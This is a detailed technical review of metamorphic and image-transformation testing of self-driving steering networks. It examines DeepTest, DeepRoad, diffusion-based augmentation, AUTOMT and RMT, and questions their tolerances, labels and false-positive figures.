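It's also hard to turn the counts into failure rates, because Tian and colleagues don't report how many altered images they used in this experiment. Only guided search allows an estimate, since they report that it generated 864 images for Rambo, 254 for Chauffeur and 221 for Epoch in their coverage experiments. If the guided-search violations come from these images, 77% of Rambo's failed, 35% of Chauffeur's and 29% of Epoch's. These rates are high, but the published algorithm picks alterations and settings at random from its list, so it can combine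 a large rotation with a strong shear. The human label may be wrong for many such images.

### How the count changes with λ

Tian and colleagues also report the counts for every λ from 1 to 10. The tolerances in this table assume an RMSE of 0.06, and the simple alterations use ε = 0.03.

| λ | Tolerance | Simple alterations | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
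| 2 | 2.1° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 4.0° | 89 | 287 | 3,732 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 4.7° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

The tolerance in degrees grows with the square root of λ, so it roughly triples between the top and bottom rows, while the violations from simple alterations fall from 23,391 to 3. Almost all of these violations were only a little larger than the errors the networks make anyway. By changing only λ, a tester could report tens of thousands of errors or practically none.

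Rain violations fall similarly, by 99%, but 31% of the fog violations and 52% of the guided-search violations remain at λ = 10. Chauffeur and Epoch together had only 336 fog violations at λ = 5, and raising λ can't add any, so at least 2,465 of the 2,801 that remain must be Rambo's. This is good evidence that these fog images seriously disturb Rambo's steering, whatever tolerance one prefers. Whether real fog would do the same depends on how closely the Photoshop effect resembles it.

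The number of violations also depends on ε. At λ = 5, the simple alterations give 95 violations with ε = 0.01 and 641 with ε = 0.05. The published figure of 4,884 for λ = 4 and ε = 0.05 looks like a copying error, because the neighbouring values of λ give 3,376 and 641, and 4,884 is also the fog count for the same λ. The thesis reprints this figure.

Tian and colleagues present λ as a way to balance false positives against missed errors. They set the tolerance relative to the network's own accuracy, which is convenient for testing but has no direct connection with safety. They don't derive λ's value of 5 from anything about driving, such as lane width or how long a car can hold a wrong angle.

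### Checking the violations by eye

Tian and colleagues looked through the reported violations and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false positives. The false positive rate was 8% for simple alterations, 6% for guided search, 3% for rain and less than 1% for fog.

They describe this check as subjective and approximate, though all of them reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives. Agreement among the people who built the tool is stronger evidence than a single opinion, but it is still weak. A reviewer looking at a still frame has to imagine where the steering would take the car, and the paper gives no written standard for what counts as safe. A review by drivers who didn't know which images DeepTest had flagged would have been a stronger check.

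The 2% also covers only mistakes among the flagged images. Nobody appears to have looked for dangerous steering among the images that passed, so the check doesn't show how many errors the tolerance let through. Rambo's fog images make up most of the total, so the overall rate mainly reflects how the reviewers judged those. The simple alterations had four times the overall rate, even though the second filter had already removed the most doubtful settings.

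The paper illustrates two false positives, one on Epoch with a frame shifted by 50 pixels and one on Rambo with a frame sheared by 0.4. Both alterations moved the road within the picture.

### When the right answer moves with the road

Changing an image's brightness or contrast, or blurring it, leaves every object where it was, so the human driver's steering angle remains a good answer until the change hides something the driver needs to see. Translation, shear and rotation move the lane in the image. A steering network computes its angle from the lane's position, so the human's angle may no longer be right.

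Suppose a camera produces images 640 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees from left to right. On a straight road with the car pointing along it, the far end of the road is in the middle of the image and the human's angle is zero. The focal length, measured in pixels, is 320 / tan 30° ≈ 554. If a tester now shifts the image 50 pixels to the right, the far end of the road appears at

$$\arctan\left(\frac{50}{554}\right)\approx5.2\text{ degrees}$$

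to the right of centre. A driver who saw this view would conclude that the car was pointing 5.2 degrees to the left of the road. By keeping the wheel straight, the driver would be 20 × tan 5.2° ≈ 1.8 metres off course after 20 metres, so the sensible reaction is to steer right. DeepTest still expects an angle near zero. If the network steers right by more than the tolerance, it gets a violation for doing what a good driver would do.

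A network given only this frame cannot distinguish a camera knocked 5.2 degrees out of line on its mount from a car turned by the same angle, because both produce the same view. The test could be defended by assuming that the camera has moved, since the car is then still pointing straight down the road and the human label of zero is correct. But the label is wrong if the car has turned, and no tolerance can fix a label that is right in only one of the two cases.

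Shear causes a similar problem. It moves a pixel at (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *sy*, *y*), so with *s* = 0.4, two points on the road that are 200 pixels apart vertically shift sideways by 80 pixels relative to each other. A road that ran straight ahead now seems to lead off to one side. Rotating the image by an angle *q* about its centre moves a point 240 pixels below the centre sideways by 240 × sin *q* pixels. That is 25 pixels for a rotation of 6 degrees and 120 pixels for 30 degrees, enough to make a centred car appear to be at the edge of its lane. The tilted horizon is a clue that the camera has rolled, but a network trained only on images with level horizons may not use it.

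By contrast, when Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA shifted or rotated a training image, they changed its steering label to match. A network that learned well from these images should steer differently when the image shifts. Under DeepTest's relation, that difference would be a violation, so the better the network had learned to recover, the more violations it would produce.

Oinar and Kim saw a related problem when they trained their own networks. With shifts of 30 to 60 pixels horizontally and 25 vertically, the networks tended to predict a value close to zero for every frame, but shifts of 5 to 10 pixels didn't cause this. This could be because they kept the original labels. The training data would then pair views that called for a correction with labels that didn't include one, and a network that couldn't fit those labels would predict close to their average, which is almost straight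 ahead.

These objections affect only a small part of DeepTest's total, since translation, scaling, shear and rotation produced 102 of the 6,339 violations. They may also affect many of the 820 violations from guided search. They don't apply to the fog and rain images, in which the road stays in place.

### Comparing outputs without a human label

In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo with DeepTest's seven simple alterations. They returned to comparing two outputs, counting a violation when a network's angle for the altered image differs from its angle for the original by more than a fixed threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, equivalent to 2.5, 5 and 7.5 degrees. This method needs no human labels and applies the same tolerance to every network.

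In ordinary software, a failure usually depends on only a few factors, so testers can often find it by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. A program with four inputs that each take three values has 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair. Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied the same idea to combinations of image alterations. They picked 19 seed frames, one for each range of steering angles found in the Udacity test data, and generated about 120 combinations of alterations for most of them.

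Before combining alterations, they tried each of the 70 separately on each frame and kept those that changed the steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees in all three networks. They kept between 16 and 50 alterations per frame, with the fewest for the frame with the sharpest right turn and the most for one from a nearly straight stretch. They kept all the blur settings for almost every frame, but did not keep rotations of 24 or 27 degrees or shears of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for any frame.

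They describe the surviving alterations as valid, but the procedure measures the networks' behavior, not whether the altered picture still calls for the same steering. This is fairly clear from the list of excluded settings, which contains a rotation of 27 degrees but not 30, and a shear of 0.6 but not 1.0. The stronger distortions must therefore have passed for at least one frame. A picture rotated by 30 degrees is no easier to drive from than one rotated by 27, but the three networks' outputs happened to stay steady. Like DeepTest's second filter, this step removes alterations that cause genuine failures on their own, so the remaining alterations only test whether individually harmless changes become harmful together.

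At the 2.5-degree threshold, more than half of the combinations caused violations for seven of the 19 frames in Chauffeur and six in Autumn. On one gentle right-hand bend, Chauffeur passed only 16% of its tests. Rambo was much steadier and had no violations for eight frames. At 5 degrees, it passed every test for 16 of the 19.

Rambo had by far the most violations in DeepTest. Fog was only part of the reason, since Rambo also had 666 of the 820 violations from guided search, which stacks alterations much as this study does. The two studies therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which of these networks is the most robust, and the ranking evidently depends on how the tester selects images and judges the outputs.

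For combinations that might change the correct steering, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use differential testing instead. They run all three networks on the altered image and count a violation if the highest and lowest angles differ by more than the threshold. Of 2,046 tests, 1,732 (85%) failed at a threshold of 2.5 degrees, 1,186 (58%) at 5 degrees and 662 (32%) at 7.5 degrees.

These rates would mean more if the networks had agreed on the original frames. For one seed frame, the paper gives the networks' angles before any alteration: −0.76 for Chauffeur, −0.62 for Rambo and −0.83 for Autumn. These are already up to 5.3 degrees apart, so by the printed formula the unaltered frame fails at both lower thresholds. Of the 121 tests based on this frame, 119 failed at 2.5 degrees and 102 at 5 degrees, and it's unclear how many of these failures the alterations caused.

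Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't try thresholds above 7.5 degrees because several frames already had hardly any violations at that level, and they were concerned about missing errors. This is a reasonable way to keep a test sensitive, but it means that they, like Tian and colleagues, chose the tolerance partly based on how many failures it produced.

Later in his thesis, Tian also drops the human label and compares the network's angle for an altered frame with its angle for the original. He then looks for original frames that are fragile. For each frame from a driving simulator, he generates several versions with heavy rain or fog and calculates the share for which the steering stays within the tolerance. If that share is below a cutoff, such as 75%, he calls the frame weak. Unlike a total count, this method can distinguish 1,000 violations spread across 1,000 frames from 1,000 violations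 concentrated in 20 frames.

Tian also trained a classifier to recognise weak frames from the values in the steering network's second-to-last layer, without generating altered versions. Its highest F1 score across three networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, was 78.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged frames that are weak with the share of weak frames that the classifier flags.) So the network's internal values contain some information about which frames rain and fog will disturb, at least for the effects Tian used to define weakness.

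## Rain and snow made by generative models

*DeepRoad* begins by criticizing DeepTest's Photoshop weather as unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepTest's fog as a dimmed copy of the original image mixed with a smoke pattern, and its rain as a group of lines drawn over a dry scene. Real rain usually wets the camera or the windscreen and blurs the view.

They also point out that real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. In even fog, an object at distance *d* keeps e<sup>−βd</sup> of its contrast, where β measures how dense the fog is. If β is 0.03 per metre, lane markings 10 metres ahead keep 74% of their contrast and markings 100 metres ahead keep 5%, so a driver can still follow the near ones. A filter that fades the whole image to 30% of its contrast hides too much of the near road and too little of the far road. If a network then steers badly, the tester can't tell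 whether the network or the filter is at fault.

Snow is even harder to simulate with filters, because it changes the texture of the road, the verges and the trees in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a generative model trained on real footage of bad weather.

### How UNIT translates an image

The model is UNIT, an existing image translator. It needs a collection of sunny images and a collection of snowy ones, but not pairs of images of the same scene in both kinds of weather. Such pairs would be very hard to collect, since the car and the traffic would have to be in the same places on two different days.

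UNIT consists of six networks, three for each kind of weather. With sunshine as 1 and snow as 2, they are:

- two encoders, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, which compress an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector
- two generators, *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>, which turn a latent vector back into an image
- two discriminators, *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, which estimate whether an image is a real photograph of their kind of weather or a generated one.

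Both encoders use the same latent space. Sunny and snowy photographs of the same scene should ideally produce the same latent vector, which would describe the road, trees and cars but not the weather. To add snow to a sunny frame *x*<sub>1</sub>, the program encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes the resulting vector with the snowy generator, which gives *G*<sub>2</sub>(*E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>)).

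Three losses, calculated for each kind of weather, guide the training:

$$\min_{E_1,E_2,G_1,G_2}\ \max_{D_1,D_2}\ \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(L_{VAE_k}+L_{GAN_k}+L_{CC_k}\right)$$

The VAE loss is low when an image encoded and then decoded in the same kind of weather looks like the original, as when *G*<sub>1</sub>(*E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) looks like *x*<sub>1</sub>. This forces the latent vector to hold enough detail to rebuild the scene. The GAN loss trains the discriminators to separate real images from generated ones and the generators to make that harder, which pushes the generated snow to look more like the snow in the footage.

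The cycle-consistency loss covers a round trip. A sunny frame translated into snow and back should return to where it started:

$$x_1 = G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1))))$$

If the translator straightened a bend in the road while adding snow and left no trace of the bend in the image, translating the image back couldn't restore it, and the loss would rise.

None of these losses directly measures whether the road has stayed in place. If the translator mirrored every scene when adding snow and mirrored it again when removing it, the round trip would restore the original image perfectly. An empty snowy road also looks just as real when mirrored, but every left-hand bend in the snowy images would have become a right-hand one. A trained translator is unlikely to make such a large change, but smaller ones can go undetected in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trees or cars may go missing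 from the generated images and that this threatens the metamorphic relation.

### The data and the relation

The sunny images come from Udacity and comprise 33,805 training frames and two test episodes of highway driving, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from a YouTube video of about 29 minutes and 1,000 frames of hard rain from another of about 69 minutes. They skipped neighbouring frames that looked alike, removed rainy frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, and reduced all images to 320 by 240 pixels.

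Since each kind of weather apparently comes from a single video, UNIT could have learned the characteristics of that video's camera, road and lighting as well as its weather. In hard rain, a car's camera would also record the wipers if it were mounted behind the windscreen.

Like Chandrasekaran and colleagues' test, this one needs no human label. It counts a violation when a network's angles for the original frame *i* and the translated frame τ(*i*) differ by more than a bound ε:

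$$|DNN(i)-DNN(\tau(i))|>\varepsilon$$

The paper reports the number of violations at four bounds.

| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
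| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The paper doesn't report how many frames were tested for each row, so failure rates can't be calculated from these counts alone. Autumn failed on 25% of the frames if the rain test covered both test episodes, or 94% if it covered only the shorter one.

Zhang and colleagues use the table to measure robustness and rank Rwightman as the most stable network and Autumn as the least. The gap between networks depends on the weather and the bound. In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman have almost the same number of violations at the 10-degree bound. Rwightman has about twice as many violations in rain as in snow, while the other two networks have far more in snow.

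### Degrees of which wheel?

The seriousness of a 10-degree change depends on whether the angle is that of the front wheels or the steering wheel. *DeepRoad* doesn't specify which. Tian and colleagues treat the Udacity labels as front-wheel angles, with a label of 1 standing for 25 degrees. Haq and colleagues (2021) adopt this reading in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, but add that they found no explicit information about the unit anywhere else.

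Two other descriptions of the data contradict it. Heyse and Bouton (2016), in *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*, call the labels steering-wheel angles. So does *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), which plots them in radians. If they are right, a label of 1 would mean one radian, or about 57 degrees, at the steering wheel. A typical car's front wheels turn roughly one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel, so they would turn less than 4 degrees.

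A rough calculation favours the steering-wheel reading. Haq and colleagues treat values above 3 degrees on the 25-degree scale as real curves and smaller fluctuations as normal driving on a straight road. But a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling at 20 m/s with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, accelerates sideways at about 5 m/s². That is half the acceleration of gravity and far too much for normal driving on a straight road. If the same label is a steering-wheel angle in radians, the sideways acceleration is under 0.8 m/s², which is much more believable.

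This makes a large difference to the results. If a car should be going straight, an error of 10 degrees at the front wheels takes it about three metres off course after ten metres. The same error at the steering wheel takes it only about 20 centimetres off course, and an error of 40 degrees about 80 centimetres. DeepTest's tolerance would also be smaller. At λ = 5 and an RMSE of 0.06, it would allow 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel, which is half a degree at the front wheels. After ten metres, the car would have drifted about 16 centimetres instead of one metre. Many of the "erroneous behaviours" in both papers could then be small corrections.

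Without Udacity's own definition, the question isn't settled, and *DeepRoad* may have converted the outputs in yet another way.

### Autumn in the rain

Autumn's violation count in rain is the same at thresholds of 10 and 40 degrees, so every frame that changed its steering by more than 10 degrees also changed it by more than 40. Chauffeur's count falls by 90% over the same range, as one would expect if some frames disturb a network slightly and others badly. The number 5,279 could be a copying error, but Autumn behaves similarly in snow, where 88% of its violations remain at 40 degrees.

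Such changes are hard to explain if the degrees measure the angle of the front wheels, which runs from −25 to 25. A change of more than 40 degrees would require the network to be steering more than 15 degrees to one side on the original frame, which highway driving rarely requires. Either Autumn's outputs went far outside this range or the degrees refer to the steering wheel.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it relies on a convolutional network and doesn't use earlier frames, as a recurrent network would. But Autumn's input is the optical flow between frames, so it does use the previous frame. This works well on ordinary frames. When Haq and colleagues ran the networks on Udacity's test episode, Autumn's average error was 0.034, compared with 0.055 for Chauffeur.

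Another possible explanation is that UNIT translates each frame separately, so a patch of snow or a blurred reflection may look different in the next frame. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves one metre between frames. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, with a 60-degree view and an image 320 pixels wide, a lane marking 20 metres ahead then moves by about one pixel. If the generated texture around it shifts by even a few pixels, the optical flow will mostly contain motion that never happened. This would affect Autumn especially, because it crops each image to the bottom half, which is mostly road.

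Rambo, which accounted for most of DeepTest's fog violations, also works from differences between frames. Chauffeur uses many frames too, but it extracts features from each one separately before combining them. So the two networks that compare pixels between frames are the two outliers. They were outliers in different tests, which made weather in different ways.

This is only a hypothesis, and DeepTest's rain results count against its simplest form, because Rambo had few violations there. Those results could still fit the hypothesis if Tian and colleagues pasted identical streaks on every frame. Identical streaks largely cancel when the network subtracts one frame from the next, whereas fog that lowers the contrast also weakens the real differences. *DeepTest* describes the filters too briefly to check this. Autumn might also do just as badly in real rain, since blur leaves an optical-flow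 program with few details to track.

A tester could separate these explanations by passing each sunny frame through UNIT's sunny encoder and sunny generator. The output is still a sunny scene, but UNIT has redrawn it frame by frame. If Autumn failed on these images too, the rain wouldn't be the cause. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control.

### An input check based on image features

The second half of *DeepRoad* describes an input check for deciding whether a car should trust its steering network on a given image. The check measures how far the image is from the training images and rejects it if it is too far away.

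Zhang and colleagues compare images using VGGNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, because comparing raw pixels doesn't work. They use the values of one layer to describe an image's content. They calculate a Gram matrix from another layer, which records which features tend to occur together regardless of position and so describes texture. They then reduce each image to a point in three dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many numbers in a few.

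For each new image, the program finds the 100 nearest of 600 randomly chosen training images and averages the distances. Most sunny images have an average between 0 and 3, while nearly all rainy and snowy ones have an average above 2. At a threshold of 2.5, the program rejects 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy images and 21% of the sunny ones.

The 21% is high, since a car with this check would reject about one frame in five on a sunny day. The other two figures are also less impressive than they look, because the sunny images come from the same Udacity recordings as the training data, while the rainy and snowy ones are real frames from the YouTube videos. The check may partly be detecting differences in camera and road rather than weather. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have needed sunny frames from YouTube or rainy frames from Udacity's car.

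The check is also in tension with the first half of the paper. If a car should refuse to steer by camera in hard rain, its steering network's output in hard rain doesn't control the car, and the violations matter much less. The check also doesn't help to decide whether a generated image is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately tried it only on real ones. For the generated images, they print examples next to YouTube frames and let readers compare, which they admit isn't very objective.

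### Valid images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge validity instead. They call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently label it. An image can be valid without being realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very unnatural and still be recognisable. A valid image may no longer show what the original did, so they checked separately whether the original label still applied.

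Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and general photographs (ImageNet). Two people judged each image, out of 220 in total, and images on which the two disagreed were left out. They also tried two automated validators. Both use a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, and treat an image as invalid if the network rebuilds it badly.

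The table compares DeepXplore, adapted here to test a single classifier, with Sinvad, which alters the latent vector of a generative model. The last column covers only images that people found valid.

| Images | Generator | Valid according to the SelfOracle validator | Valid according to people | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 58% |
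| SVHN | DeepXplore | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Most of Sinvad's house-number images show a different number from the one the test expects, even though they look convincing, so the classifier was often right when the test marked it wrong. The 9% can't be applied to DeepRoad, because none of these images show roads and UNIT doesn't search for failures. Sinvad searches for images that change the classifier's answer, which favours images that really have become another digit. Its results still show that a natural-looking generated image can have the wrong label, and printing a few good-looking examples can't rule this out.

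The MNIST results also show why distance from the training data is a weak test of validity. People could easily read DeepXplore's digits, but the validator rejected most of them, often because the background was no longer completely black. DeepRoad's input check could reject an image of a drivable rainy road for a similar reason. Across all the images, the automated validators agreed with people 78% of the time.

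### Diffusion models inside a simulator

Later driving tests build a validity check into the generator. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to change a driving simulator's camera images while the car drives. To make an image, a diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Unlike UNIT, the model is already trained on a very wide range of images, so the tester can ask for a desert or a dust storm without first collecting footage of one.

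They compare three ways of using such models. Instruction-editing gives the model the whole image and a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting uses the simulator's exact map of which pixels are road, keeps those pixels and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then adds noise to the whole image and removes it again, so that the old road blends into the new surroundings. An outline of the original edges guides the refinement.

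A separate network then marks the road in the original and altered images, and the program scores how well the two shapes match, from 0 to 1. It discards any altered image that scores below 0.9. This removed about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from plain inpainting.

To test the check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same in both. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

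| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

The paper's headline figure is that only 3% of images wrongly passed, or 3 of all 87 pairs. Those 3 were 6% of the 51 images that the check accepted and 13% of the 23 that people considered invalid. The check also wastes usable images, since people saw nothing wrong with the road in 16 of the 36 it rejected. Even so, it gives much better grounds for trusting a test image than *DeepRoad* had.

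Diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which is too slow for a running simulation, and successive frames can come out very different. Baresi and colleagues therefore use them to make 2,000 image pairs for each condition and method, and train a small translator, a CycleGAN, to imitate the results. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and adds less than 2% to the length of a test. Using one small network for the whole drive should also make successive frames more alike, but none of the paper's metrics measures this.

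The tests covered DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer network based on a vision transformer, in nine conditions ranging from "sunny" to "dust storm". A collision or a departure from the lane counted as a failure.

| Network | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
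| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

The simulator's own conditions produced 31 failures across the four networks. Baresi and colleagues describe their 600 failures as 20 times as many, but that total combines three methods. Inpainting with refinement, the most realistic of the three according to a second survey, alone found about three times as many failures as the simulator's conditions.

Over two thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, whose images people rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may mislead the networks, and note that these images also lie further from the training data. DeepRoad's original complaint about unrealistic images therefore applies here too, even though every image had to pass a check on the shape of the road. The vision transformer, however, failed almost as often on the most realistic images as on the least realistic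 ones, so its failures are harder to attribute to the generator.

Sunny, summer and afternoon conditions produced 69 of the 600 failures. Baresi and colleagues chose these three because they resemble the networks' training data. They nearly provide the control that *DeepRoad* lacks, and the results suggest that redrawing a scene can cause failures even without bad weather, though the edits also changed the scenery.

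A smaller experiment used InterFuser in the CARLA simulator. The altered images led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions with other vehicles, while the unaltered images led to none. This time the validity check also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, but it compares shapes, and a traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green. The small translator redraws the whole frame, so some of the red lights may have lost their colour.

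Baresi and colleagues left rain and snow out of their generated conditions because a slippery road may call for different steering even if its shape is the same. DeepRoad was built to produce this weather, but its validity check was less careful than theirs.

### Generating the whole video

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) deals with the frame-by-frame problem more directly. The program edits a single image, for example by adding a pedestrian or changing the weather to snow. It then passes this image and the car's motion to VISTA, a model trained on driving video, which generates the rest of the sequence. Snow in the first frame should therefore carry over into the next.

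The source images come from 217 driving sequences recorded in Germany and 167 Udacity sequences from California, each ten frames long. Automated checks accepted 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones. The most common problem was that the requested change wasn't visible in the image.

Liang and colleagues then showed 118 of the accepted tests to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers rated the tests' realism at 3.61 out of 5 on average, and 64.5% of the tests scored above neutral. One video looked blurred and unnaturally smooth, and in another the editing tool had removed some trees to make room for pedestrians. The drivers didn't agree very well, with an agreement score of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what you'd expect by chance.

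The drivers also judged whether each network's speed and steering were reasonable.

| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Test reports no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 14.8% of all tests, but the drivers considered about a third of the violations to be acceptable driving. In one of these, the program had added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers thought safe enough. The drivers also objected to the network's behaviour in many tests that it passed. DeepTest's developers arrived at their 2% false positive rate by looking at still frames themselves, and that rate looks optimistic by comparison. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many of Liang and colleagues' tests expect the car to slow down.

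Two of the six networks in this study use several frames at once. Their violation rates were 12 to 18%, within the 9 to 28% range of the four single-frame networks. The frame-by-frame hypothesis would predict this for consistent video, but the support is weak because neither multi-frame network takes optical flow or frame differences as input, and Liang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with frames edited one at a time.

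Generating the whole video also makes the original drive a less reliable guide to the right steering, because after the first frame the road ahead is no longer the one the camera recorded. Real footage of the same road in sunshine and in rain would avoid both problems, but neither *DeepRoad* nor these two later studies used any.

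## Relations that expect the driving to change

The tests so far mostly require the steering to stay the same when the image changes. A network can pass them by not reacting to anything. If a tester adds a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and the steering doesn't change, the network still passes a test that forbids change.

In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained one copy of the Epoch network to predict steering and another to predict speed. The steering copy looked very robust, with no violations when they removed the lane lines from the road and a 1.5% violation rate when they replaced buildings with trees. But when they added a pedestrian at the roadside, the speed copy failed to predict a lower speed in 55% of the tests.

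A directional relation specifies which way the output should move, and sometimes how far. If *v*(*x*) is the predicted speed for the original image and *v*(*x*′) the speed for the altered one, "the car should slow down" means *v*(*x*′) < *v*(*x*). "The car should slow down by at least 30%" means

$$\frac{v(x)-v(x')}{v(x)}\ge0.3$$

so a prediction of 40 km/h has to fall to 28 km/h or less. Most directional relations are about speed, and a tester can't apply them to a network that outputs only a steering angle. Each of them also depends on an assumption about the scene.

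| Change to the scene | Expected output | When the expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the image | The steering angle keeps its size and changes sign | The correct side of the road matters, or the camera is off-centre |
| Add a pedestrian or vehicle ahead | The speed falls | The car has already stopped, or is already slow enough for something else ahead |
| Add a speed limit sign | The speed falls | The car is already below the limit |
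| Turn day into night | The speed falls, or at least does not rise | For "falls": the car can already stop within the distance it can see |

A relation that requires the car to slow down at night can flag reasonable driving as an error. Suppose the headlights show 40 metres of road, the car takes one second to react and it brakes at 7 m/s². From 80 km/h it needs about 57 metres to stop, so it should slow down. From 50 km/h it needs about 28 metres, so a driver could reasonably keep the same speed. Requiring only that the speed does not rise avoids this false positive, but then a network that can't tell day from night passes.

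### Mirroring the road

If *m* flips an image left to right, the mirror relation for a steering network *f* is

$$f(m(x))=-f(x)$$

Negative angles mean left in this example. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles needs about −3.2 degrees at the front wheels to follow a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres. The mirrored image shows a right-hand bend, which needs about +3.2 degrees, so the two angles should add up to zero. If the network returns −3.2 for the original and +2.0 for the mirrored image, they add up to −1.2, and the test fails at a tolerance of 1 degree.

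One possible cause is that the network steers 2.6 degrees into either bend but also has a constant pull of 0.6 degrees to the left. A rain test would not reveal this pull, because it shifts both angles equally and cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. The mirror test adds the angles, which doubles the pull. On a straight road, a steady 0.6 degrees would move the car about 75 centimetres sideways within 20 metres.

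Mirroring also swaps the two sides of the road. If an American car is in the right-hand lane of a straight two-lane road, the mirrored image shows it in the left-hand lane. An American driver would recognise this as the lane for oncoming traffic and move right. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, steering in an arc towards the middle of the right-hand lane 30 metres ahead takes about 1.2 degrees. The mirror relation still requires zero, so at a tolerance of 1 degree the model fails the test for returning the car to its own side.

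Whether this counts as a false positive depends on what the network is for. If it only has to stay in its current lane, the relation is reasonable. But if it was trained only on American roads, its training data may not include any images with the centre line on the right. A violation could then mean that the network can't handle British roads, without revealing any fault in how it drives on American ones. Testing on single-lane, one-way streets avoids most of this difficulty.

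The position of the camera can also break the relation. If the camera is mounted 20 centimetres to the right of the car's centre line, it is 20 centimetres right of the lane's centre when the car is centred in its lane. In the mirrored image, it appears to be 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre. A network that has learned the camera's offset should then steer right, even on a straight road, because the image matches one taken when the car is 40 centimetres too far left.

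Relations based on geometry can find real bugs. Iqbal, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Euro NCAP Standards with Metamorphic Testing*, tested the lane-keeping assistant that comes with MATLAB, a widely used engineering program. They first ran 40 ready-made scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, and found no failures. A relation they call "equivalence under geometric transformation" then immediately exposed an unknown bug, which MATLAB's developers confirmed and corrected. The developers' confirmation is stronger evidence than a count of violations. However, the assistant is conventional engineering software, and a steering network has no equivalent line of code to correct.

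### From a driver's handbook to an inequality

Testers wrote the early relations directly into their programs, so adding a new one required more programming. Deng and colleagues built a tool, RMT, that accepts a relation as an if-then sentence in ordinary English. For example, a tester can write that if a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%.

RMT analyses the grammar of the sentence and compares its nouns with a fixed list of things found in traffic scenes. "Person" isn't on the list, but it scores 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to "pedestrian", above the cutoff of 0.75, so RMT treats the two as the same. RMT also matches the verb to one of three operations (add, remove or replace), so "appears" becomes "add". It takes the direction, the "at least" and the number from the second half of the sentence and turns them into the inequality above.

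It then edits the image. To add a pedestrian, it pastes in a cut-out from another photograph where the road surface ends. To remove lane lines, it takes a map that labels each pixel in the scene and relabels the lane-line pixels as road, and a generative model draws a new image from the map. To create a night scene, it uses UNIT, the image-translation model that DeepRoad uses to add snow.

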